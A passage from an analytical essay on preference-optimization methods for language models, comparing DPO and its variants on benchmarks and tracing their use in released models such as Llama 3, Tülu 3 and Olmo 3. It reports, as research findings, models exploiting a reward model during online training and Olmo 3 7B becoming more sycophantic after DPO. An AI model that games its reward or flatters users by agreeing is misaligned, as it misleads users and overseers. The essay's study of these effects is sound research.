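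With only five runs per loss, the test could easily miss a large advantage, so it can't show that two losses are equally good. The paper claims an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But DPO's spread between runs was 2.3 points, and by a standard calculation at the corrected threshold, the true difference would have to be nearly eight points to give that chance of detection.

ORPO's lead might also come mainly from the SFT term, which makes up most of its loss, rather than from learning preferences. SFT alone scored 54.4 in the study's main comparison, slightly more than ORPO.

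A software bug gives another reason to doubt the p-values. The training code did not pass the random seed to the component that orders the data, so many runs that should have differed were identical. Xiaoyi Li found the bug afterwards and disclosed it. In the 20-loss experiment, 12 of the loss functions produced exactly the same final training loss for all five seeds. If the training was identical, the test scores should have been too, because the models always picked the most probable token. But the paper reports a spread in test scores for every loss function and does not explain where it came from. The p-values depend on that spread.

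After fixing the bug, Xiaoyi Li reran training three times for each of five methods. SFT averaged 54.4, IPO 52.2, KTO 51.2, DPO 49.1 and SimPO 38.7. All three IPO models scored higher than all three DPO models, by 3.2 points on average. Three runs per method is a small sample, but the rerun is better evidence than the original experiment. It suggests that the choice between IPO and DPO mattered on this task.

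### How SimPO's margin swamped the signal

The settings probably explain the one significant result. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* describes them as published defaults for the 20 losses, but it used a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

In SimPO, the ratio γ/β is the margin by which the chosen answer's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected answer's. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the margin is 0.5, so the chosen answer's typical token must be about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, the margin is 5, and the typical token must be about 150 times as probable, which hardly any real pair of answers could achieve.

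The table shows the σ term in SimPO's gradient, which sets the weight on a pair, under each setting. As in DPO, the weight should be large for a pair in the wrong order and shrink as the order improves.

| Chosen answer's lead in average log-probability | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| −0.23 (the earlier example pair) | 0.81 | 0.63 |
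| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

With the recommended settings, the weight falls by more than two thirds between a pair that the model gets badly wrong and one that it gets clearly right. With the settings in the 20-loss experiment, the weight hardly changes, because the constant margin of 0.5 is much larger than β times any realistic difference between the answers. Training therefore gives almost equal weight to every pair, including those that need no further correction. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the corresponding weight from DPO could make a model degenerate.

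SimPO depends on its margin more than DPO does. Çağatan and Akgün show that a loss like SimPO's follows from the same derivation as DPO's if the RLHF objective rewards variety in the policy's outputs instead of penalizing drift from a reference model. This derivation doesn't produce the length normalization or the margin, which Meng and colleagues added for practical reasons. Çağatan and Akgün describe the margin as a fixed substitute for the reference model, which in DPO sets a different margin for each pair. In the earlier worked example, DPO's margin is 0.1 × (−60 + 55) = −0.5, a lower target because the reference model favoured the rejected answer. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, so a badly chosen margin affects all of them.

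Other losses besides SimPO probably had unsuitable settings too. Every method had a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, twice the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO and a fifth of the rate they recommend for KTO. SPPO's training loss diverged to 84, though SPPO still came third in accuracy. Using the same settings for every method is fair only if they suit every method equally well, and these losses use β in different ways. On mathematics problems, Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best results from SimPO with a β of 20, which is 200 times the value in the 20-loss experiment.

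### A ranking that depends on how answers are extracted

Xiaoyi Li also compared methods at four model sizes. Among the five offline methods, SimPO scored lowest at 1.5 billion parameters and highest, at 85.8%, at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last.

The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, while the main comparison at smaller sizes trained all of the parameters. LoRA might therefore have caused the reversal at 7 billion. Xiaoyi Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3 billion parameters and got similar scores, which makes this less likely, but nobody trained all the parameters at 7 billion.

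The scoring rule is a bigger problem. GSM8K answers are numbers, which the scoring software has to find in the model's text. The software accepts a number only in the expected format under the strict rule, but also looks elsewhere in the text under the flexible one.

| Model or training | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | Not reported |
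| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | Not run | Not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 15.3 | Not reported | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under the strict scoring rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT and DPO each raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score by about 20 points. The score at this size mostly measures formatting, so it is weak evidence about which loss improves mathematical ability more. The check on LoRA used the strict scores.

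At 7 billion parameters, SimPO comes first under the strict rule and fourth of five under the flexible one, where DPO comes first. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO under the strict rule is only about 1.4 times the standard error for a test of this length. Oddly, SimPO scores higher under the strict rule than under the flexible one. This can happen if a model gives its answer in the right format and then writes other numbers, which the flexible rule may pick up. Xiaoyi Li argues, reasonably, that these formatting effects help explain the reversal. But that makes the result a finding about how models present their answers, which is much narrower than a reversal in how well the methods work.

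Gorbatovski and colleagues found no such reversal with tuned settings. On GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B, SimPO scored 78.9% and DPO scored 83.0%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, SimPO scored 85.9% and DPO scored 87.3%. They started from base models instead of chat models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO that Xiaoyi Li calls SGRPO scored 58.0%, higher than both SFT and DPO. It took about 2.8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, it scored slightly below DPO and used far more GPU time, possibly because a model that small produces too few correct answers to learn from. There were no reinforcement learning runs at the larger sizes.

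Two other versions of GRPO, which calculate the loss over whole answers instead of single tokens, scored only 39.6% and 5.2%. These differences make it hard to believe that the loss barely matters, except perhaps among offline preference losses.

The advantage also disappeared outside the training task. On MATH, a set of harder problems, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. On three tests of general reasoning, their averages were within half a point of each other and of the starting model. The choice of starting model made by far the largest difference. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75.8% before any of this training, while no method brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model above 60%.

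### What defenders of the variants can say

Neither comparison covers everything the variants were designed for. Meng and colleagues developed SimPO for chat, and a small model's scores on school mathematics are a poor guide to its chat performance. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments, SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gain may well be real, though smaller than the original paper claimed. Gorbatovski and colleagues' eight methods did not include KTO, the most popular loss that treats each answer separately.

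A variant can also be useful without being more accurate. KTO can train on labels for single responses instead of preference pairs, and SimPO saves memory and time. ORPO's single training stage is a weaker argument for using it, since ORPO matched DPO only when it was trained in two stages.

Dropping the reference model causes problems in online training, however. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with reinforcement learning, using the objective from their derivation of SimPO. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version learned to exploit the reward model and failed to beat SFT, even at low learning rates. Training with the usual KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher. They suggest that SimPO works offline partly because a fixed dataset limits what the policy can learn to exploit.

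Changing the loss can matter more when the data has a known fault. One example is Yamamoto and Kawahara's correction for style, whose value would not show up in a general ranking of losses on clean data.

A theoretical result also suggests that the tested losses share a flaw and that a better loss would need a different structure. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) studied a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if such a loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

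For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model already gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the goal is to reflect people's preferences in proportion, training should not change those probabilities. With β or τ at 0.1, the ideal DPO policy would give A about 99% of the time and the ideal IPO policy about 80%. Many developers would be happy with that because most people prefer A, so whether it counts as a flaw depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues propose a loss called EXPO that avoids the effect, and report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data. But they ran that comparison themselves, so EXPO needs the same independent test as the earlier variants.

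## Whether the gains held in larger models and production training

Most of the comparisons so far used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, trained for research papers rather than for release. The fourth premise of the argument also requires the gains to carry over to larger models and practical use. When people say that a method "replicated", they can mean that somebody reran the experiment and got the same result, that the method had the same advantage in a larger model, or that a developer used it to train a released model.

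A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Gorbatovski and colleagues still found SimPO ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard, though by a smaller margin, but in Xiaoyi Li's experiments SimPO's ranking reversed between models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Adoption is weak evidence that a method is the best one available. A team may choose it because its engineers know it, its software supports it, or it needs little enough computing to run dozens of times while they improve the data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) chose a version of DPO for *Tülu 3* largely because it was simple and fast, and wrote that PPO might well have done better with more computing and tuning. Adoptions are also not independent of one another. The Allen Institute for AI led the work on Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, three of the best-documented models trained with DPO, so they count for less than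 three independent adoptions would. Adoption does show that a method works well enough to be worth keeping for models of the size it was used on.

### DPO at 70 billion parameters

Six months after DPO appeared, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied it to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They called the resulting models Tülu 2+DPO and described training the largest as the first stable use of DPO at that size. They copied Zephyr's settings and preference data, and were surprised that the settings worked for all three models. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 processors.

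The table shows how much DPO changed each score compared with SFT alone. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, Codex-Eval tests programming, and ToxiGen measures the share of toxic outputs, so a decrease is an improvement. The AlpacaEval scores come from the original version, which doesn't correct for length.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
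| MT-Bench (out of 10) | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Codex-Eval | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| ToxiGen | −6.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average, without MT-Bench | +1.6 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

DPO still clearly improved chat performance at 70 billion parameters. The raw AlpacaEval gain shrinks with size, but only because the larger models had less room to improve. DPO removed 43% of the losing comparisons at 7 billion parameters, 50% at 13 billion and 63% at 70 billion. Some of this may be length bias, however, because DPO made answers 15% longer at the smallest size and 40% longer at the largest.

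Results were worse outside chat. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 17.8 points on TydiQA, which pulled its overall average below that of the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues overstate the result in their introduction when they claim that DPO improved open-ended answers without degrading the models' capabilities. They report the multilingual loss later, and suggest that it arose because the training data was mostly English and that adding other languages might prevent it. Without TydiQA, the average gains would have been 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0 points, still getting smaller as model size increased.

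### Meta's version for Llama 3

Meta had the resources to run PPO and tried it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less computing than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. This is the strongest example of a large company adopting a university method for production training.

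Annotators created the preference pairs by talking with the models, comparing answers from two different models at each turn, and marking how strongly they preferred one. Meta discarded pairs that annotators rated as close. It went through six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, collecting new comparisons in each round and training DPO mainly on the latest batches. The best models from earlier rounds wrote the answers in those batches, so the data stayed fairly close to on-policy, which made up for much of what the original offline method lacked.

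Meta also changed the loss in two ways. It left out formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO tries to make them more and less likely at the same time, and Meta found that this could make a model repeat itself or stop abruptly. The other change was an SFT term on the chosen answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

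The SFT term was meant partly to prevent likelihood displacement. If it is averaged per token, the pair in the earlier worked example has a loss of 0.371 + 0.2 × 1.45, or about 0.66. In the "late" row of that example, where the chosen answer has become much less likely, the total still falls to about 0.58, so a term this small discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

β was 0.1, as in Zephyr, but the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was 20 times Zephyr's. DPO's usual settings evidently don't carry over to every model and dataset.

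### Tülu 3 and its test of three losses

Tülu 3 shows much more clearly what DPO contributed, because Lambert and colleagues released the model after every stage. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and trained them with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, which they ran with PPO, a program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct.

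Tülu built its preference pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback procedure, in which GPT-4o rated answers written by newer models. Tülu's own SFT model wrote some of the answers, which made part of the data on-policy. The smallest model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. Compared with DPO on UltraFeedback alone, the new data raised the average score by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion.

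Their loss was length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's implicit reward by its length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Length-normalized DPO combines DPO's reference model with the averaging used in SimPO. With β set to 5, the implicit rewards for the example pair are 5 × 2 = 10 and 5 × (−6) = −30. Dividing these by the answers' lengths of 40 and 50 tokens gives 0.25 and −0.6, for a margin of 0.85 and a loss of about 0.356. Ordinary DPO with β at 0.1 had a margin of 0.8 for the same pair, so the two settings push the model about equally hard for answers of this length.

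The choice of loss was based on an early experiment with UltraFeedback. Each method started from the same SFT model, which had an average score of 55.7.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model, but it was tried in six runs and ordinary DPO in just one. Its best run also made one pass over the data, while the ordinary DPO run made three. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, length-normalized DPO scored 53.4. The four length-normalized runs that used DPO's learning rate and number of passes scored between 46.8 and 55.7, compared with 55.2 for DPO. The experiment was a sensible way to pick a working recipe, but it doesn't show that length normalization improves DPO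 or that SimPO is a poor method.

Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts and preference data. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours. They had not tuned the reward model, so the result is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform. Still, the similar scores and the difference in compute explain why a team that wanted to test many datasets would prefer DPO.

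### What DPO added at each size

The next table gives Tülu 3's scores after each stage. The average covers 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. The safety score rewards refusing harmful requests and, on some tests, answering harmless ones.

| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
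| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | Average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

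DPO raised the average at every size, by 4.1, 3.6 and 2.1 points, and contributed more than RLVR each time. It was also cheap. The final DPO run for the smallest model took 80 GPU-hours, or $160 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, while the RLVR run took 520 GPU-hours and added 0.4 points. (The DPO figure leaves out the cost of generating and rating the pairs.)

Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO added about 20 points at every size. On the nine other benchmarks that all three models share, the average gain was 2.0 points at 8 billion parameters, 1.2 at 70 billion and 0.3 at 405 billion. Part of this decline is a ceiling effect, since the largest model already solved 93.6% of GSM8K problems after SFT. But DPO also lowered the largest model's score on MATH, where it had plenty of room to improve. As with Tülu 2, the improvement in chat held up at scale much better than the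 other improvements. Safety scores also fell after DPO at all three sizes.

DPO may help the reinforcement learning that follows. When Lambert and colleagues started RLVR from an SFT model and from a DPO model, both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the weaker SFT model had to move further from its starting point to get there. Starting from a stronger model usually gave better results on test problems.

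### Delta learning and Olmo 3

By 2025, the Tülu 3 data had become a standard to beat, and it depended on GPT-4o and a pool of strong models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen answers needed to be good. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on pairs in which even the chosen answer came from a small, weak model. When Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers, the resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official DPO version. The two were nearly tied, even though the chosen answers were much worse than those in the Tülu 3 data.

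DPO learns from the difference, or delta, between two answers, so it can improve a model even when both answers are worse than the model's own. Suppose a model writes answers worth 7 out of 10, and the pairs contain a 5 and a 3. SFT on the better answers would teach the model to write 5s. DPO instead teaches it what separates a 5 from a 3, perhaps checking a calculation or answering the whole question, and doing more of the same may turn a 7 into an 8. In one experiment, the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which is worse than the Tülu model at GSM8K. DPO on these pairs still raised the Tülu model's GSM8K score by 5.5 points. Zephyr's earlier results had suggested a similar effect.

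*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the idea in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Like Tülu 3, these models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the paper reports gains at each stage for the version that reasons step by step before it answers. It says the contrast between answers improves the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone can achieve and prepares it for reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

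Choosing answers by the size of the model that wrote them requires almost no labelling, but it also teaches the model being trained other habits that separate the large model from the small one. The same 2026 study found that Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not remove the increase. Training on only the large-and-small-model pairs produced more sycophancy than training on only the judged pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara found a similar problem with style.

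DPO was a tiny part of Olmo 3's cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the initial 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Their DPO jobs used 64 GPUs each, and a full search over learning rates took about 18 hours, so a single job cost at most about $2,300, less than a thousandth of the total. They later extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. At the same price, the extension cost about $226,000, roughly 100 times as much as one DPO job.

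### Other recipes from 2025

The company Liquid AI combined several of the academic ideas in one formula for its LFM2 models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega f(\Delta-m)+\lambda\, g(\delta)\big]$$

Δ is the margin from length-normalized DPO, and *m* is an extra margin like SimPO's γ. δ is the difference between the two answers' length-normalized rewards after each is passed through the sigmoid function. The weights ω and λ and the functions *f* and *g* determine how the two parts contribute. With β at 5, the example pair has a Δ of 0.85 and a δ of σ(0.25) − σ(−0.6), or about 0.21.

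One choice of settings in the formula gives length-normalized DPO. Another keeps only δ and gives a length-normalized version of APO-Zero, one of the pointwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. Competing academic losses are thus different settings of one formula, which is consistent with the small differences between most of them in controlled tests.

Nvidia's models moved towards reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model for which Nvidia used DPO in one branch of training to improve tool calling, the model's ability to operate other software. The model attempted multi-step tasks, and a program checked whether the database ended in the right state. Nvidia repeated DPO in stages to keep the data on-policy. This approach keeps the DPO loss but drops the original method's fixed dataset and human preferences. Nvidia used a separate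 RLHF step to improve general helpfulness, and saw a trade-off there between chat and reasoning.

For the next generation, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, reinforcement learning across many environments and RLHF as the main stages of post-training. DPO is not listed, though it may have kept a smaller role. The model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the company used GRPO and trained on all the tasks at once, whereas it had trained earlier models on them in separate stages. Scores on a wide range of reasoning and tool-use benchmarks rose steadily during this training.

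### Which ideas survived

The table compares the main academic ideas with these recipes.

| Idea | Use in documented recipes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3, Olmo 3; Nemotron Nano 2 for tool calling | Survived, often as a stage before reinforcement learning |
| Length normalization | Tülu 3, LFM2 | Survived, combined with a reference model |
| SFT term in the preference loss | Llama 3 | Survived as a small addition |
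| Single-label losses, such as KTO | LFM2's formula can score answers separately, but takes pairs | Survived only in part |
| Losses without a reference model, such as SimPO | Tülu 3's developers tested SimPO and rejected it | Little sign of adoption |
| One-stage training, as in ORPO | Llama 3, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and both Nemotron models keep a separate SFT stage | Little sign of adoption |

Saving memory was one of the main reasons to drop the reference model, as SimPO does. Lambert and colleagues removed that advantage by running the reference model once, before training, and storing the results. ORPO avoids a separate SFT stage, but this matters less to developers who want to tune each stage on its own data, as the Tülu and Olmo teams did.

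The ideas on the list tend to fit into an existing DPO program. Adding length normalization or an SFT term takes a line or two of code and doesn't change the rest of the process. KTO can use judgments of single responses, but this is little help to a developer who can generate as many pairs as it wants from other models.

Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks as of 2026 that DPO gives a good model but not the best one. The Tülu 3 results fit this view, since RLVR raised the largest model's average by another 1.1 points and its MATH score by 7.4. The way Olmo's developers spent their money once they had a working model also fits it.

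Nobody outside closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows whether the same is true there. They may use DPO, an unpublished method derived from it or something unrelated. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. The recipes that anyone can study come from developers who chose to publish them. Several of these developers had much smaller budgets than the leading companies, so the published recipes probably make a cheap method like DPO look more common than it is.

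## Whether cheap checking or money explains the speed

The argument's third premise, that researchers produced new methods quickly, is easy to confirm. The fifth, that cheap checking explains this speed better than industrial money does, is much harder to test because cheap checks, cheap runs and good free inputs all became available within a few months of one another.

### A year of new methods

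The SimPO paper appeared just under a year after the DPO paper. The table lists the main methods alongside the models, data and benchmarks that became available over the same period.

| Date | New methods | Models, data and checks |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | | Judging by GPT-4, introduced with the chat model Vicuna; OpenAssistant data; StableVicuna |
| May–June 2023 | DPO | MT-Bench |
| September 2023 | | Mistral 7B |
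| October 2023 | IPO | UltraFeedback; Zephyr |
| November 2023 | | Tülu 2, with DPO at up to 70 billion parameters |
| February 2024 | KTO | |
| March 2024 | ORPO | |
| April 2024 | | Llama 3; Arena-Hard |
| May 2024 | SimPO | |

IPO came out nearly five months after DPO, but ORPO followed KTO by little more than a month. SimPO used both Llama 3 and Arena-Hard, which had come out about a month earlier.

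These five are a small part of the total. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts about 168 works into a taxonomy, which amounts to around seven a month for nearly two years. Some of them are analyses, so the number of new methods is lower. Researchers adjusted β for each batch, ordered the pairs from easy to hard, scored single tokens or reasoning steps, and had models label their own data. The survey covers three different methods called CPO and three called SPO.

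Quality rose much more slowly than the number of methods. Liu and colleagues compared the main losses on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, using the same four starting points as Meng and colleagues. The table gives average scores, where "Start" means the released chat model in the two chat rows and the model after SFT in the other two.

| Starting model | Start | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
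|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 25.4 | 25.2 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 31.9 | 31.7 | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 34.9 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 38.6 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

RRHF and SLiC-HF are about as old as DPO, yet SLiC-HF has the highest score on the Llama base model, ahead of all the later methods. Liu and colleagues rank ORPO first in their text, but their table contradicts this. The one large gain is ORPO's lead on the Mistral base model, and more than half of it comes from a single test of instruction-following. On the chat models, no method beat the starting point by more than 0.1. These tests give little sign of a year of steady improvement, although they understate the value of preference training because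 they don't measure the quality of conversation, where it usually helps most.

*PORT* (June 2024) found much the same on school mathematics. With each method tuned separately, DPO solved 58.9% of GSM8K problems, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. Lambert concludes in his textbook that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. The third premise is therefore true of methods but doubtful for improvements, and the main question is why so many people proposed new losses.

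### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Cheap checks | Work takes off when good checks appear, and expensive methods benefit as well as cheap ones |
| Low run cost | Researchers prefer cheap methods even when the same checks favour expensive ones |
| A simple formula | Many small changes to one equation, including some with no experiments on language models |
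| Inherited inputs | Work takes off when somebody releases a better model or dataset |
| Publication incentives | Many claimed gains, which shrink when other people test them |

DPO's simple formula played a part, since it was easy to modify. By mid-2024, the DPO trainer in the TRL library offered seven losses, according to *RLHF roundup*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. IPO fits this explanation best, since Azar and colleagues needed neither a judge nor a language model to propose it. But the formula was public from May 2023, so its simplicity can't explain why the well-known DPO models all came months later.

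Publication incentives are also consistent with the record. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 7.5 points in its developers' tests and 2.5 in an independent comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* cites a precedent, a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators, which found that most of the many variants did no better than the original under controlled conditions. A kinder explanation, from the newsletter, is that progress in a new academic field tends to look "horizontal and expansive, rather than forward" because newcomers are making their first contributions. Because academics in every field need publications, incentives don't explain why this subject attracted so many people, though they help explain what those people did with cheap experiments.

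That leaves checks, run costs and inputs, and it's possible to set these against one another in three places.

### What arrived last

Work did not take off soon after the judge benchmarks appeared, which suggests that a lack of good checks was not what had held the field back. The developers of Vicuna used GPT-4 as a judge in March 2023, two months before DPO appeared, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of their judging. MT-Bench followed in June. By September, developers were competing on AlpacaEval, where Xwin-LM 70B became the first model to beat GPT-4. Yet Lambert recalls that people needed until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. In the meantime, groups released many chat models trained with SFT or reinforcement learning, but in his view none of them markedly changed the field.

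Then, within a few weeks, Mistral AI released a better small base model, the group led from Tsinghua released UltraFeedback, and the Zephyr team discovered that DPO needs a very low learning rate. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a post from November 2023, describes the low learning rate as clearly necessary and suggests that something about UltraFeedback also helped. The usual default for training language models was 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times the rate that worked, so it is easy to see why people missed it.

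Two of these three were inherited inputs, which fits the inputs explanation better than the checking one. Anyone could have found the third, the learning rate, without new data or a new model by trying many settings and scoring the results, which is much easier when runs and scoring are cheap. The Zephyr team found its final recipe this way.

The timing shows that checks weren't the last condition to be met, but they may still have been necessary. A forest fire started by lightning also depends on dry wood, even if the wood had been dry for months.

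Luck may also have played a role. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, written about a year after ChatGPT's release, suggests that the open models that broke through used DPO partly by chance, and that UltraFeedback and DPO's ease of implementation helped. If so, a well-run PPO project with the same data might have made PPO popular instead.

### The same judges with more expensive runs

PPO offers a cleaner comparison because using a judge model to score answers on MT-Bench costs about $10 whether the model being tested was trained with DPO or PPO. If cheap checks were enough to produce fast academic work, academics should have done plenty of it on PPO too.

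For a while, benchmark scores even favoured reinforcement learning. In late 2023, a group at Berkeley released Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 8.09 on MT-Bench. Lambert notes that this beat every model except GPT-4 at the time. Zephyr had scored 7.34 and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model 7.89. Starling had different training data and a different starting model, so its score doesn't prove that its algorithm was better. But a researcher who followed the benchmark would have had good reason to work on reinforcement learning.

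Most academics worked on DPO anyway. The evidence is indirect but consistent. By April 2024, DPO and similar methods often led the academic benchmarks, which prompted Xu and colleagues to compare DPO with PPO. DPO models can also serve as reward models through their implicit reward, and they were common from the start on *RewardBench* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's leaderboard for reward models, because so many people had trained them.

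The obvious reason for the speed is the cost of each run, as long as that includes labour. PPO needs more memory and time than DPO, and it is harder to get right, as Huang and colleagues found. The free software was also poor. The abstract of *DPO Meets PPO*, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, calls the open-source version of PPO "largely sub-optimal", and Interconnects reported in 2024 that prominent people in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken.

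PPO also needed a reward model that was accurate on many kinds of text, and nobody had given one away. Interconnects estimates that a general enough dataset for training one costs on the order of millions of dollars. An academic group with free judges, competent programmers and a good university cluster could therefore still be unable to do RLHF the way OpenAI did.

This comparison is the strongest evidence against the fifth premise. Checking cost the same for both methods, but research went mainly to the one with cheaper runs and simpler requirements. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of computing, labour and missing data, which all made PPO harder, but all three are problems that money can relieve and a better benchmark can't.

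### Exact answers and the return of reinforcement learning

The reverse comparison would keep run costs the same and improve only the check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes closest. A program that compares a number with the correct answer is cheaper and faster than GPT-4, and far less affected by a friendly tone or a bulleted list. But the comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning also costs more per run than DPO.

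Attention certainly moved toward reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, a March 2026 post about the library's redesign, says that methods such as GRPO "shifted the center again", and that rewards for mathematics, code and tool use often come from automatic checks. Lambert compares the excitement over DPO variants in 2024 with that over reinforcement learning in 2025. Neither source counts papers or separates universities from companies, so it remains unclear whether work outside industry became any faster.

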